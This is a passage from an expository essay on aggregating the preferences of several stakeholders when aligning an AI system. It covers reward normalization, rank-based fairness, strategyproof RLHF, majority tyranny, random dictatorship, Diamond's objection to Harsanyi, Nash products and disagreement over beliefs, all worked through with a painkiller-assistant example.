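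Real projects still have to choose a normalization. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible results of a policy for allocating donor hearts, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity. They used about 40 questions per participant to learn how much weight each person gave each goal, then merged the weights into one objective and optimized a policy for it. On that objective, the current US policy achieved 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and their policy achieved 95%.

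Only the ratios between a person's weights are meaningful. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore scale each person's weights so that they either add up to 1 or form a vector of length 1. The two methods are equivalent for one person, but they give different averages across people, and neither average is more correct. Suppose one participant cares only about the first of two goals and another cares equally about both. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average gives the first goal three times as much weight as the second. If each vector has length 1, the average gives the first goal about 2.4 times as much.

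### Comparing policies by rank

Alamdari and colleagues use only each stakeholder's ranking of the policies, so they need no units of reward. To measure ranks by volume, they represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often, in the long run, the system is in each situation and takes each action there. These frequencies add up to 1, and the system must enter each situation as often as it leaves it. Because these conditions are linear, the possible points form a body with flat sides, called the state-action occupancy polytope. They recover a policy from its point by dividing the frequency of each action in a situation by the total frequency of that situation.

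A stakeholder's average reward is the sum of the frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. All the policies that give a stakeholder the same average reward therefore lie on a flat slice through the body. The slice through a given policy separates the better policies from the worse ones, and the policy's rank is the share of the volume on the worse side. Multiplying the stakeholder's rewards by 5 doesn't move the slice, so the ranks don't change.

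The painkiller example has only one situation, so the body is the triangle of lotteries over A, B and C. For the first stakeholder, the slice through C meets the edge between A and B at the lottery that gives A 80% of the time. The policies better than C make up a fifth of the triangle, so C ranks at 80%. C also ranks at 80% for the second stakeholder.

A policy is q-quantile fair if it ranks at q or higher for every stakeholder. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches 1/e, or about 37%, however many stakeholders there are and whatever they want. Their proof uses the centroid, the body's center of mass. Branko Grünbaum published a proof in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Each stakeholder's slice through the centroid is such a cut, so the centroid is at least as good as 37% of all policies for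 every stakeholder. No higher guarantee holds in general. If there are many actions and each is the only one that some stakeholder objects to, every policy ranks close to 1/e or lower for at least one stakeholder.

The guarantee is weak because the centroid does not depend on what anyone wants. In the painkiller example, it gives each of the three replies a third of the time and ranks at 45% for both stakeholders, far below C's 80%. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues search for the highest q that some policy can reach, a rule they call max-quantile. They guess a value of q and calculate the reward a policy must give each stakeholder to rank that high. A linear program then checks whether any policy gives everyone the required reward. If one does, they raise the guess, and if none does, they lower it. In the painkiller example, max-quantile selects C.

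### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared rules by simulating an inspector who looks after five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, so there are 243 possible situations. At each step the inspector can check one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. A warehouse the inspector doesn't check has a 50% to 80% chance of moving to the next worse stage. Each stakeholder cares about some of the warehouses and loses reward when one of those has an incident.

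In one scenario, five stakeholders each cared about a different warehouse. In another, ten stakeholders cared about random sets of warehouses. The researchers estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten random versions of each scenario. They then measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well and rises as the gaps grow. To calculate it, they put each stakeholder's result on a scale from that stakeholder's worst possible policy to their best.

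| Rule | Gini index, five stakeholders | Gini index, ten stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.202 |
| Highest reward for whoever is worst off | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Most stakeholders who rank the policy at 90% or higher | 0.079 | 0.126 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.063 |

The policy with the highest total reward almost ignored one stakeholder. Alamdari and colleagues also tried to give as many stakeholders as possible their best policy, but the result served one perfectly and ignored nearly everyone else. Max-quantile produced the most equal results in both scenarios. With ten stakeholders, however, the Borda count did slightly better on the Nash product, which rewards large gains as well as equal ones.

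The researchers deliberately gave the stakeholders unequal scales in the comparison that produced the gap between 0.439 and 0.019. They multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random factor, between 0.25 and 5 in the five-person scenario, and then added up the raw rewards. One stakeholder's incidents could therefore count twenty times as much as another's purely because of the units. This fairly tests what happens when a developer adds up rewards without thinking about scale. But the comparison doesn't include a sum of range-normalized rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using ranks and how much from removing the arbitrary factors.

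Ranking by volume also makes the result depend again on how the replies are listed. If the developer lists reply A twice, in two wordings that everyone finds equally good, the body of policies has four corners, two of which are versions of A. A larger share of its volume is then good for the first stakeholder and bad for the second, so C's rank falls from 80% to 64% for the first stakeholder and rises to 96% for the second. Max-quantile, which had picked C every time, now gives A about 24% of the time. A range-normalized sum wouldn't change, because the second copy doesn't widen any stakeholder's range. A policy's rank can also depend on whether volume is measured in the space of frequencies or the space of action probabilities, because the two volumes generally aren't proportional.

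A high rank may also be worth less than it sounds. Suppose an assistant answers a hundred equally important questions, and can answer each in a way the stakeholder likes or dislikes. Most policies give the stakeholder close to half of the best possible total, so a policy that gives them 59% already beats about 96% of all policies. In a system that handles many situations, a policy could be in every stakeholder's top 5% and still be only a little better than average for each of them.

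### Exaggerating on a fixed scale

Ranks and normalized ranges protect against accidental differences in scale, but they don't stop a stakeholder from lying. For example, a different second stakeholder might like C best, tolerate A and see no value in B, with rewards of 0.3 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The first stakeholder's true rewards are still 1, 0 and 0.8, but they might report 0.2 for C.

| | First stakeholder, honest | First stakeholder, exaggerating | Other stakeholder | Sum, honest | Sum, exaggerating |
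|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The lie changes the choice from C to A. The first stakeholder gets 1 instead of 0.8, and the other gets 0.3 instead of 1. Normalizing the range can't prevent this, because both reports already run from 0 to 1. The other stakeholder could respond by reporting A as 0, which would make C win again, 1.2 to 1. The first could then lower its reported value for C further.

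Exaggeration can leave a stakeholder worse off. With the original pair, if the first stakeholder reports C as 0, A and B tie at 1 and C gets only 0.8. If a coin flip breaks the tie, the first stakeholder gets an expected 0.5 instead of the 0.8 they would have had by telling the truth.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in chatbot training, where the people who label the data may want to steer the result. In one of its examples, responses have two qualities. One labeler cares only about the first quality and the other only about the second. Response *a* scores 1/2 on both, while response *b* scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. If both labelers are honest, *a* wins with a total of 1 to 3/4. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike the second quality exactly as much as the other labeler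 likes it. The second quality then cancels out, *b* wins by 3/4 to 1/2, and the first labeler gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

They also prove that a single strategic labeler can do almost unlimited damage to an existing method that maximizes total reward. In their example, the labeler claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and the optimized policy follows that feature. This is a worst case that requires the labeler to know a lot about the other labelers and the available responses. A paid labeler working through a queue of comparisons lacks that knowledge and has little reason to use it, but an industry group or a political campaign might have both. Alamdari and colleagues expect manipulation to be harder when the developer infers rewards from how people behave, because a liar would have to act out the false preferences convincingly.

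### A majority against a minority

People can also lose influence when everyone is honest. The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid harming someone. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used more than 18 million of these choices, made by 1.3 million people, to fit a vector of weights on the victims' features for each person. It then averaged the vectors into one to decide new cases, which is a way of merging rewards first.

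*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzes this averaging for a population of two groups. Everyone in a group has the same vector, and all the vectors have length 1, so differences in scale play no part. The paper calculates how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. Even with honest reports, the minority wins less often than its share of the population. In this model, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes if the two vectors are at right angles, and only about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart. The more the vectors oppose each other, the more they cancel out, leaving an average that points mostly in the majority's direction.

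If the groups can report strategically, the minority does even worse. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average exactly matches the majority's true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable pair of reports, where neither group could do better by changing its own. For a minority of 30%, a stable pair exists if the true vectors are less than about 155 degrees apart, but not if they are further apart.

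The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that people report their vectors directly and know the other group's size and the direction of the average. Visitors to a website don't know either. The result for honest reports doesn't require this knowledge, and it is more worrying for a developer who thinks of averaging as a neutral default.

Using a median can limit the effect of exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeler's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature, so an extreme weight shifts the result no more than a moderate one on the same side of the median. They then choose the policy that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and the policy approaches the highest total reward as the numbers of comparisons and labelers both grow.

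These guarantees need strong assumptions. Rewards must depend linearly on known features, and the system must be able to raise or lower each feature independently of the others. A system choosing among three fixed replies, such as A, B and C, can't do that. The median labeler must also be close to the average one, which is plausible when opinions scatter evenly around a center, but not when the population splits 70 to 30. Feffer and colleagues point out that with one majority and one minority, the median is the majority's vector, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

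### Drawing one stakeholder at random

The developer can handle both problems by picking one stakeholder at random and following whatever that person wants. A minority of 30% then wins 30% of disputes on average. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then they want the system to follow their true preferences.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that essentially no other way exists to get these incentives without waste. In his setting, each voter ranks at least three options without ties, and a rule turns the rankings into a lottery over the options. The rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities underlie their true ranking. If a strategy-proof rule also never gives any chance to an option that everyone ranks below the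 same alternative, it must draw one voter, with probabilities that don't depend on the rankings, and choose that voter's favorite. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, explain that if the rule must also treat all voters alike, each voter must have the same chance of being drawn, which gives the rule called random dictatorship.

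Random dictatorship, like the coin toss between A and B, is one way to merge behaviors after optimization. The theorem is therefore the best argument for merging after optimization when stakeholders may lie.

It is efficient only in a limited sense. The coin toss between A and B passes Gibbard's test because no other reply ranks above either of them for both stakeholders. Yet both stakeholders prefer C to the coin toss when C is worth 0.8, and a rule that uses only rankings must treat this case the same as one where C is worth 0.4. Requiring that no other lottery ever be better for everyone, given their actual utilities, makes things worse, because Gibbard showed that the only strategy-proof rule is then to let the same person decide every time.

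Letting stakeholders report how much they like each option doesn't help a strategy-proof rule find a good compromise. The economist Aanund Hylland proved this in 1980, in a paper he never published. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof. In their model, each voter reports utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, with a single favorite at 1. Random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that always choose an option when it is everyone's favorite. Other rules become possible if voters can't report very small differences in utility. But as the smallest difference they can report shrinks toward zero, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship.

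The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores everyone's second choice. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 options, where each voter has a different favorite and all of them rank the remaining option second. Random dictatorship never chooses that shared second choice. In the painkiller example, C is the shared second choice, and each stakeholder gets 0.3 less without it.

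Ties cause a further difficulty. The first stakeholder is indifferent between A and the version of it that mocks the second stakeholder, so a policy optimized only for the first could settle on either. The obvious repair is to draw a random order of stakeholders instead of a single one, and let each in turn narrow down the options that the earlier ones left tied. This is still strategy-proof, but it can be inefficient. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four voters in which it leaves a one-in-six chance of choosing one of two options that all four would give up for better odds on the other two. They also prove that with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship that treats all voters and all options alike can avoid both this kind of inefficiency and manipulation.

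If all rewards are zero or more, drawing one of k stakeholders at random and using their best policy achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the highest possible total reward. This is because each stakeholder has a 1/k chance of getting their own best policy, which is worth at least as much to them as the policy with the highest total. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof method of training on human feedback can guarantee more than 1/k. The random draw is therefore as good as any strategy-proof method in the worst case, but with a thousand stakeholders it guarantees only one-thousandth of the highest possible total, which is almost worthless.

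The random draw should be compared with what summing achieves once people exaggerate. If both stakeholders in the painkiller example report 1 for their favorite and 0 for everything else, the sum is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If the developer breaks the tie between A and B with a fair coin, each stakeholder gets an expected reward of 0.5, the same as under the random draw. Merging rewards first keeps its advantage of 0.3 for each stakeholder only if both report truthfully how much they like C.

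## Diamond's objection and the fairness of lotteries

Drawing a stakeholder at random can be defended on the grounds that it keeps people honest and that it is fair. The economist Peter Diamond appealed to fairness in 1967 in the best-known objection to Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose the health assistant has only two replies, A and B, and no compromise. With equal weights, A, B and a fair coin toss between them all have the same sum, so a developer who maximizes the sum can have the assistant always give A. The second stakeholder then has no chance of getting the reply they prefer. The coin toss gives them a chance, and Diamond thought this made the toss strictly better than A.

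*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) illustrates the intuition with a trial. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge held that lots should have decided who had to leave the boat, because they put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guard against partiality. Preventing partiality would be a reason to draw lots even if an equal chance had no value in itself. If a company always breaks ties in favor of its own customers, outsiders may never notice, but they can check a public coin toss.

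### The premise Diamond attacks

Diamond objects to the independence axiom as it applies to the group. His case doesn't involve the Pareto premise, because the two stakeholders disagree. The first would rather have A for certain, and the second would rather have the coin toss. The axiom implies that the toss can't be better for the group than A, because the group gets A if the coin lands heads and B, which it considers exactly as good, if it lands tails.

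This is hard to object to when one person is indifferent between tea and coffee. But neither stakeholder is indifferent between A and B. The group is indifferent only because one member's gain offsets the other's loss, and Diamond argues that how the group decides who loses also matters.

The developer could toss a coin, but only when the weighted sums tie exactly. If the first stakeholder's weight is 0.51, maximizing the sum means choosing A every time. The philosopher John Broome finds such a jump from a coin toss to certainty implausible. On his theory, people have claims to a good when fairness requires that they receive it, and a claim doesn't disappear because someone else's is slightly stronger. He therefore favors lotteries weighted by the strength of the claims. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies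 this to two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 51% chance of survival and the other with 49%. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney. But if the figures were 99% and 1%, a weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to someone it almost certainly wouldn't save. The philosopher Brad Hooker calls that kind of result a great unfairness.

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that even so we should save the five without tossing it. He also holds, in a passage that *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes, that it is perfectly fair for all the candidates to get nothing. On that account, an assistant that refuses to answer anyone is as fair as one that tosses a coin, so fairness can't be the developer's whole objective. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*,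 goes further and denies that equal prospects have any intrinsic worth. The person who loses the toss, after all, gets what they would have got if the developer had picked the other option without a toss.

### Nature's coin toss

Harsanyi replied in 1975. According to Epstein and Segal, he doubted that lotteries make anything fairer, and argued that we wouldn't need artificial ones even if they did, because the accidents of birth and life are already random. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". On this argument, chance has already decided who belongs to which group in the assistant example, so a developer who always gives A is accepting the result of that earlier lottery.

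Epstein and Segal accept that nature's lottery can be enough. They agree with Harsanyi that randomly reallocating everyone's genes would be no improvement. But they note that a weighted sum would be the same with or without the reallocation, whereas under their own theory the reallocation can be a loss, because people no longer have equal claims after nature's draw.

But their axioms don't settle when nature's draw counts as a lottery. In one of their examples, two people differ only in eye color and one must go to war. If society is indifferent about which of them goes, it should hold a lottery. If it has a rule of drafting whoever has green eyes, it may regard the draw as having already happened. The first description seems more natural for a developer, because someone who chooses A knows which group will benefit, while someone who chooses a coin toss doesn't.

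### Counting the toss as part of the outcome

In 1989, the economist Mark Machina retold Diamond's case with a mother who has one sweet and two children, and who strictly prefers to toss a coin for it. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* builds on this example to show that even very weak notions of fair chances conflict with the independence axiom.

Broome answers the objection by describing the outcomes more fully. A sweet that a child wins in a fair toss is a different outcome from a sweet the mother hands over. In the assistant's case, suppose that losing a fair toss is worth 0.2 to a stakeholder, because they had a chance, while losing without a toss is worth 0. The coin then gives each stakeholder an expected 0.6. The equal-weight sum is 0.6 for the coin and 0.5 for A, so the coin ranks higher and nobody has to give up an axiom. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social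 situations*, also argues that if the toss is better, the original utilities left out something relevant.

This saves the theorem, but it doesn't help a developer much. Reward models for chatbots usually score the text of a reply, and the text of A is the same whether or not the developer tossed a coin, so someone would have to ask the stakeholders how much the toss is worth to them. The theorem also needs a ranking of every lottery over the new outcomes, including one that gives "A after a fair toss" for certain. That lottery is impossible, because a fair toss might have produced B. And if we may redescribe outcomes whenever we dislike what the axiom implies, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

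*Social welfare functions and fairness* ranks the allocation procedures themselves. The group still maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but those utilities needn't be linear in the probabilities of each allocation. A fair coin toss can therefore be worth more than the average of its two outcomes. The developer still needs to know what the stakeholders think of procedures as well as replies.

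### Tossing again

Suppose the mother tosses the coin and her daughter wins. The son argues that a minute ago his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving his sister the sweet, so she should toss it again. If she agrees, the same argument applies after the next toss, and nobody ever gets the sweet.

The mother can reply that her son has had his chance. To reject this, he has to assume that her preferences should depend only on what can still happen, which decision theorists call consequentialism. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's answer that this assumption is a dynamic version of the separability that people who reject expected utility already deny. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarizes his alternative: after the toss, a person should take account of the risks already borne, which leads them to carry out the original plan.

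Epstein and Segal give a numerical example of this. Two people have to share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and two units of money. The first unit of money is worth 2 to a person and the second is worth 1 more. The group wants to maximize the product of their expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the unit of health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49.

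After the toss, the winner has health and the group is about to hand out the money, which it planned to split at one unit each. If the group now ignores the outcome in which the other person won, it will break its plan, because one unit each would give utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, while giving the loser all the money would give 10 and 3, with a product of 30. If it still counts that outcome at its original probability of one half, it will keep the plan, because the change would reduce the product of expected utilities from 7 × 7 = 49 to 6 × 7.5 = 45.

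This problem arises in practice with chatbots. If a chatbot tosses a new coin for every reply, a patient who wants the figures can keep asking until A comes up. Four attempts produce A at least once 94% of the time, so the second stakeholder no longer has close to an even chance. To keep the lottery fair, the system has to store the result of the first toss and reuse it whenever the patient asks again.

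### Equal chances or equal results

Someone who cares about equality can apply that concern before or after a lottery is resolved. Let u be the list of the stakeholders' utilities and W a function that favors even distributions. Ex ante egalitarianism ranks lotteries by W(E[u]), the value of W for the stakeholders' expected utilities. Ex post egalitarianism ranks them by E[W(u)], the expected value of W across the possible results. If W is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's rule, the two are always equal.

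Suppose W is the product of the two stakeholders' utilities. Ex ante, the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and A scores 1 × 0 = 0, so the coin toss ranks higher, as Diamond wanted. Ex post, both results of the toss have a product of 0, so the coin toss scores 0, the same as A. Fleurbaey notes that any ex post egalitarian rule ranks the two options equally in Diamond's case, because one person ends up with everything either way. Diamond's objection therefore supports equal chances rather than equality in general.

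The two views differ more sharply when C exists but is worth only 0.4 to each stakeholder. The ex ante rule scores the coin at 0.25 and C at 0.16, so it chooses the coin. The ex post rule scores the coin at 0 and C at 0.16, so it chooses C, although both stakeholders would rather toss the coin. This violates the Pareto premise but avoids a result that leaves someone with nothing.

The ex ante rule also has a problem, because it chooses the coin over C but ranks both A and B below C. The group therefore knows in advance that it will prefer C to whatever the toss produces. Fleurbaey gives the example of a climate change that will harm either the low latitudes or the high ones and make the distribution of well-being much worse either way. If everyone's chances of gaining and losing balance out beforehand, an ex ante rule treats this change as harmless, even though it ranks both possible outcomes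 as worse than no change.

Epstein and Segal defend the ex ante view with a theorem that replaces independence with two other conditions. The first is weaker than independence, and the second contradicts it:

- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other odds.
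- Randomization preference: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries but some members prefer one and some the other, an even toss between them is strictly better than either.

They keep expected utility for individuals, continuity for the group and a strong Pareto condition. They prove that the group must then maximize a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. The function increases with each person's expected utility and strictly favors mixtures. In one simple version, the group maximizes the square of the average expected utility, minus K times the variance between people. K sets how much the group dislikes unequal expectations, and K = 0 gives the same ranking as an equal-weight sum. With two people and K = 1, the formula is the product of their expected utilities. With three or more people, the product is no longer quadratic and can violate mixture symmetry.

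Fleurbaey works on the ex post side. One defect of the usual ex post rules is that they can overrule people's preferences even when no inequality is possible. Suppose W is the sum of the square roots of people's utilities, and the choice is between 0.45 each for certain and a gamble with an even chance that everyone gets 0.9 or everyone gets 0.1. Each person prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is 0.5, but the rule ranks the certain 0.45 higher.

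Fleurbaey's rule converts each possible result into an equally distributed equivalent, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. The gamble scores 0.5 and ranks first. He derives this form by requiring that the group never prefer a lottery that is certain to turn out worse by its own ranking, and that it follow unanimous preferences when there is either no risk or no inequality. The rule still assigns no value to flipping Diamond's coin. It also makes a policy for one part of the population hard to evaluate without considering everyone else, including people the policy can't affect.

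### Multiplying instead of adding

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of expected utilities, called the Nash product. Each utility is a person's gain over having no agreement, and the eligible policies are those that leave nobody worse off than they would be without one.

Multiplying the first stakeholder's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. But the ranking does depend on the zero point, which is what each stakeholder gets if the agreement fails. In the case with only A and B, suppose the first stakeholder could then get 0.3 from another chatbot. If the assistant gives A with probability p, the product of the gains is (p − 0.3)(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.65. This alternative raises the first stakeholder's chance of getting A from 50% to 65%. That may be a sensible way to describe bargaining between companies, but it is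 a less attractive way to treat patients.

Unequal weights become exponents, so the rule maximizes u₁ʷ × u₂¹⁻ʷ, where w is the first stakeholder's weight. With only A and B available, the rule gives A with probability w, as a random draw in proportion to the weights would. The rule and the draw give different results when C is also available, for example when C is worth 0.8 to each stakeholder and the first has a weight of 0.9.

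| Rule | What the assistant does | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Always A | 1 | 0 |
| Random draw of separate policies | A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted product | A half the time, C half the time | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The weighted product gives the first stakeholder the same expected value as the random draw and leaves the second four times as well off. It also avoids the weighted sum's all-or-nothing treatment of a stakeholder with little weight.

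Scott Garrabrant builds a general theory of rational choice on this rule and calls it geometric rationality, because the weighted product is a geometric average. His theory lets an agent strictly prefer a lottery to everything it might produce, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule out, so he gives up the independence axiom. His example is a married couple who must choose between Atlanta, which Alice prefers, and Boston, which Bob prefers. We can add numbers by supposing that Atlanta is worth 6 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and Boston is worth 2 to Alice and 7 to Bob. If they choose one city outright, the product is 12 for Atlanta and 14 for Boston, so they choose Boston.

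Now Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, worth 2 to Alice and 10 to him, and they will certainly go if he gets it. Planning on Boston as the fallback gives Alice an expected 2 and Bob 9.4, for a product of 18.8. Planning on Atlanta gives them 2.8 and 8.4, for a product of about 23.5. The couple switch to Atlanta because Bob will probably do well anyway. Under independence, adding the same chance of California to both options could never reverse their choice between Boston and Atlanta.

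If the job falls through, someone hoping to exploit the reversal might offer to move the couple to Boston for a small fee. Like the mother, they can refuse because Atlanta was part of a plan that was fair as a whole.

Critics reply that this is a procedure for making joint decisions, not a preference. Groups may have good practical reasons to use a rule that would be irrational for one person, but Harsanyi's theorem still describes what it takes for a group to have rational preferences. Critics also object that Bob could compensate Alice, and that both might then do better than under the lottery or the fallback plan. Garrabrant accepts that a sum works well when people can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he intends his example for decisions too large for such transfers.

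For someone designing an assistant, much of the dispute over the word "preference" is about labels. The developer has to choose a policy and may need only a fair procedure for choosing it. But the critics identify a real engineering constraint. A system that maximizes the product can't recalculate from scratch at every step, as the health-and-money example showed, and no single scalar reward will reproduce its ranking of policies.

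### What the coin does for merging afterwards

Diamond's coin example seems to support optimizing a separate policy for each stakeholder and then choosing one at random. Varying the value of C shows the limits of that argument.

| Rule | No C | C worth 0.4 | C worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | A, B and the coin tie | A, B and the coin tie | C |
| Fair draw of separate policies | Coin | Coin | Coin |
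| Product of expected values | Coin | Coin | C |
| Expected product | A, B and the coin tie | C | C |

Maximizing the product of expected values selects the fair draw until C is worth more than 0.5, and then selects C. Diamond's objection gives no reason to prefer the fair draw to a C worth 0.8, because C also gives both stakeholders equal expected value, and more of it. An automatic draw ignores this because the separate policies contain no information about C.

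Diamond's objection therefore gives a developer a reason to maximize a concave function of the stakeholders' expected rewards, meaning one that favors evenly spread values over extremes. This still merges the rewards before optimizing, though not by summing them. The developer has to apply the function to whole policies. In the earlier case of painkillers and infant doses, applying it to each question separately leads to two coin tosses, and both stakeholders would rather trade the questions.

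The argument for a draw is stronger if the developer has only the finished policies, or if every known compromise is bad.

### One draw or many

A real assistant gives millions of replies, so "toss a coin" could mean several things. The developer could draw one policy before launch and use it for everyone, draw once for each user, or draw again for each reply. If rewards add up across replies and nobody can repeat a question to get a new draw, all three give each stakeholder the same expected total, but they differ in how evenly the results turn out.

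With one draw before launch, one group gets its way for the life of the system and the other gets nothing. With a separate draw for each of 1,000 replies, each group will almost always get its way about 450 to 550 times. The expected product of the groups' average rewards is 0 with one draw and 0.24975 with 1,000, close to the 0.25 from an exactly even split. Frequent draws can therefore satisfy people who want equal results as well as people who want equal chances.

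But an assistant that answers the same groups this often doesn't need chance, because it could alternate between A and B and split the replies evenly. Diamond's case depends on an indivisible good, and repeated replies make the good divisible. The coin matters more when each person faces the decision only once. For example, a patient who asks a single urgent question gains nothing from somebody else getting the other answer tomorrow.

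Jain and colleagues study such decisions, including job interviews, medical treatments and places on training programs. They worry most about people whom every decision-maker rejects. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring tools, so a mistake in one ranking can shut someone out of many jobs. In simulations, the researchers gave half the places to the people with the strongest claims and filled the rest by weighted lottery among the people nearest the cutoff. When there were places for a quarter of applicants and claims followed a bell curve, this lowered expected utility by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected fell by over 20%.

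They also tested a partial lottery on Swiss data about who would remain unemployed for at least a year. It reduced utility by only 0.8%. The ordinary ranking wasn't very accurate, since about 63% of the people it selected stayed unemployed that long. When predictions are this uncertain, some of the apparent loss of utility from a lottery may not be real.

These results don't transfer directly to chatbot replies, which aren't scarce in the same way. If each group cares only about the answers its own members get, the assistant can give A to one group and B to the other. A conflict remains when the company must set one policy for everyone, or when people care about what the assistant tells others. Jain and colleagues also exclude some decisions from lotteries. A criminal court, for instance, has to judge each defendant's case on its own merits, because defendants aren't competing for a limited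 number of acquittals.

### Lotteries that everyone accepts

A developer may not need the best lottery if there is one that every stakeholder accepts. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) give each stakeholder a minimum expected value and look for a lottery that meets all the minimums. One possible use they describe is a service that sends 90% of its traffic to a capable but risky model and 10% to a more robust one, and so meets risk limits that neither model would meet alone.

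In one example, three stakeholders consider three options, and each option falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum. A lottery over the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies all three stakeholders. Choosing this lottery doesn't require comparing utilities between people, because each stakeholder only has to judge whether it is good enough for them.

Their method also doesn't require stakeholders to state exact utilities. Stakeholders accept or reject a proposed lottery, and anyone who rejects it is asked about mixtures of an option they accept and one they don't, to find the odds at which their answer changes. A few such turning points are enough to work out every lottery that person would accept. Each new proposal respects all the limits found so far, and the process continues until everyone accepts a lottery or none remains. In the worst case, the number of questions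 that any always-correct method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

The search can fail, for example when the assistant has only A and B and each stakeholder insists on an expected value of at least 0.6, because the two expected values always add up to 1. Choo and colleagues treat this failure as a sign that the developer should stop adjusting the odds and look for new options. A reply like C, worth 0.8 to each stakeholder, would satisfy both.

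The method assumes that stakeholders judge lotteries by their expected value. A safety team that does so might accept sending 10% of traffic to a risky model. But if the team holds that the model must never handle certain questions, expected value is the wrong test, because no choice of odds will make the model acceptable for those questions.

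## Stakeholders who disagree about the facts

Unlike a bet on a coin toss, many decisions that an AI system makes for people depend on facts whose odds nobody knows, and those people may estimate the odds very differently. In the painkiller example, the two groups might disagree even if they share the same values. Suppose both value a correct figure at 1, a wrong figure at 0 and a referral to a pharmacist at 0.8. If the first group thinks the assistant gets 95% of doses right, it prefers A, which it expects to be worth 0.95. If the second group thinks the assistant gets only 60% right, it prefers B. Measuring the error rate would settle this dispute, but a developer who treats it as a clash of values will look for a compromise instead.

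People can also disagree about facts and values at once. The two disagreements sometimes cancel out, so that everyone wants the same action for incompatible reasons.

### An agreement that needs someone to be wrong

Ann and Bob each own half of a business and share an AI agent that can sign contracts for them. The value of one contract depends on whether a new law passes. Ann thinks the law has an 80% chance of passing, and Bob thinks it has a 20% chance.

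| | Law passes | Law fails | Expected, by own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | −12 | 5.6 |
| Bob | −12 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

Both want the agent to sign, although together they lose 2 whatever happens. A policy optimized for Ann with her beliefs signs the contract, and so does a policy optimized for Bob with his. Drawing one of these policies at random or multiplying their output probabilities therefore leads to signing too. If the developer instead adds the two utilities and uses any single belief, the expected total is −2 and the agent refuses.

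That refusal depends on equal weights. If Ann has a weight of 0.8 and the developer shares her belief, the weighted sum is about 3, because the contract then mostly moves money from Bob to Ann, who has more weight.

Also, merging rewards first helps only if the rewards are for outcomes. Chatbot reward models score replies, so the scores already include people's beliefs about what a reply will lead to. If a developer asks Ann and Bob to compare signing with not signing, both choose signing, and any reward fitted to their answers will favor it. Adding up each person's expected gain also favors signing, with a total of 5.6 + 5.6 = 11.2. To refuse the contract, the developer has to find out what Ann and Bob want separately from what they expect.

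### Spurious unanimity

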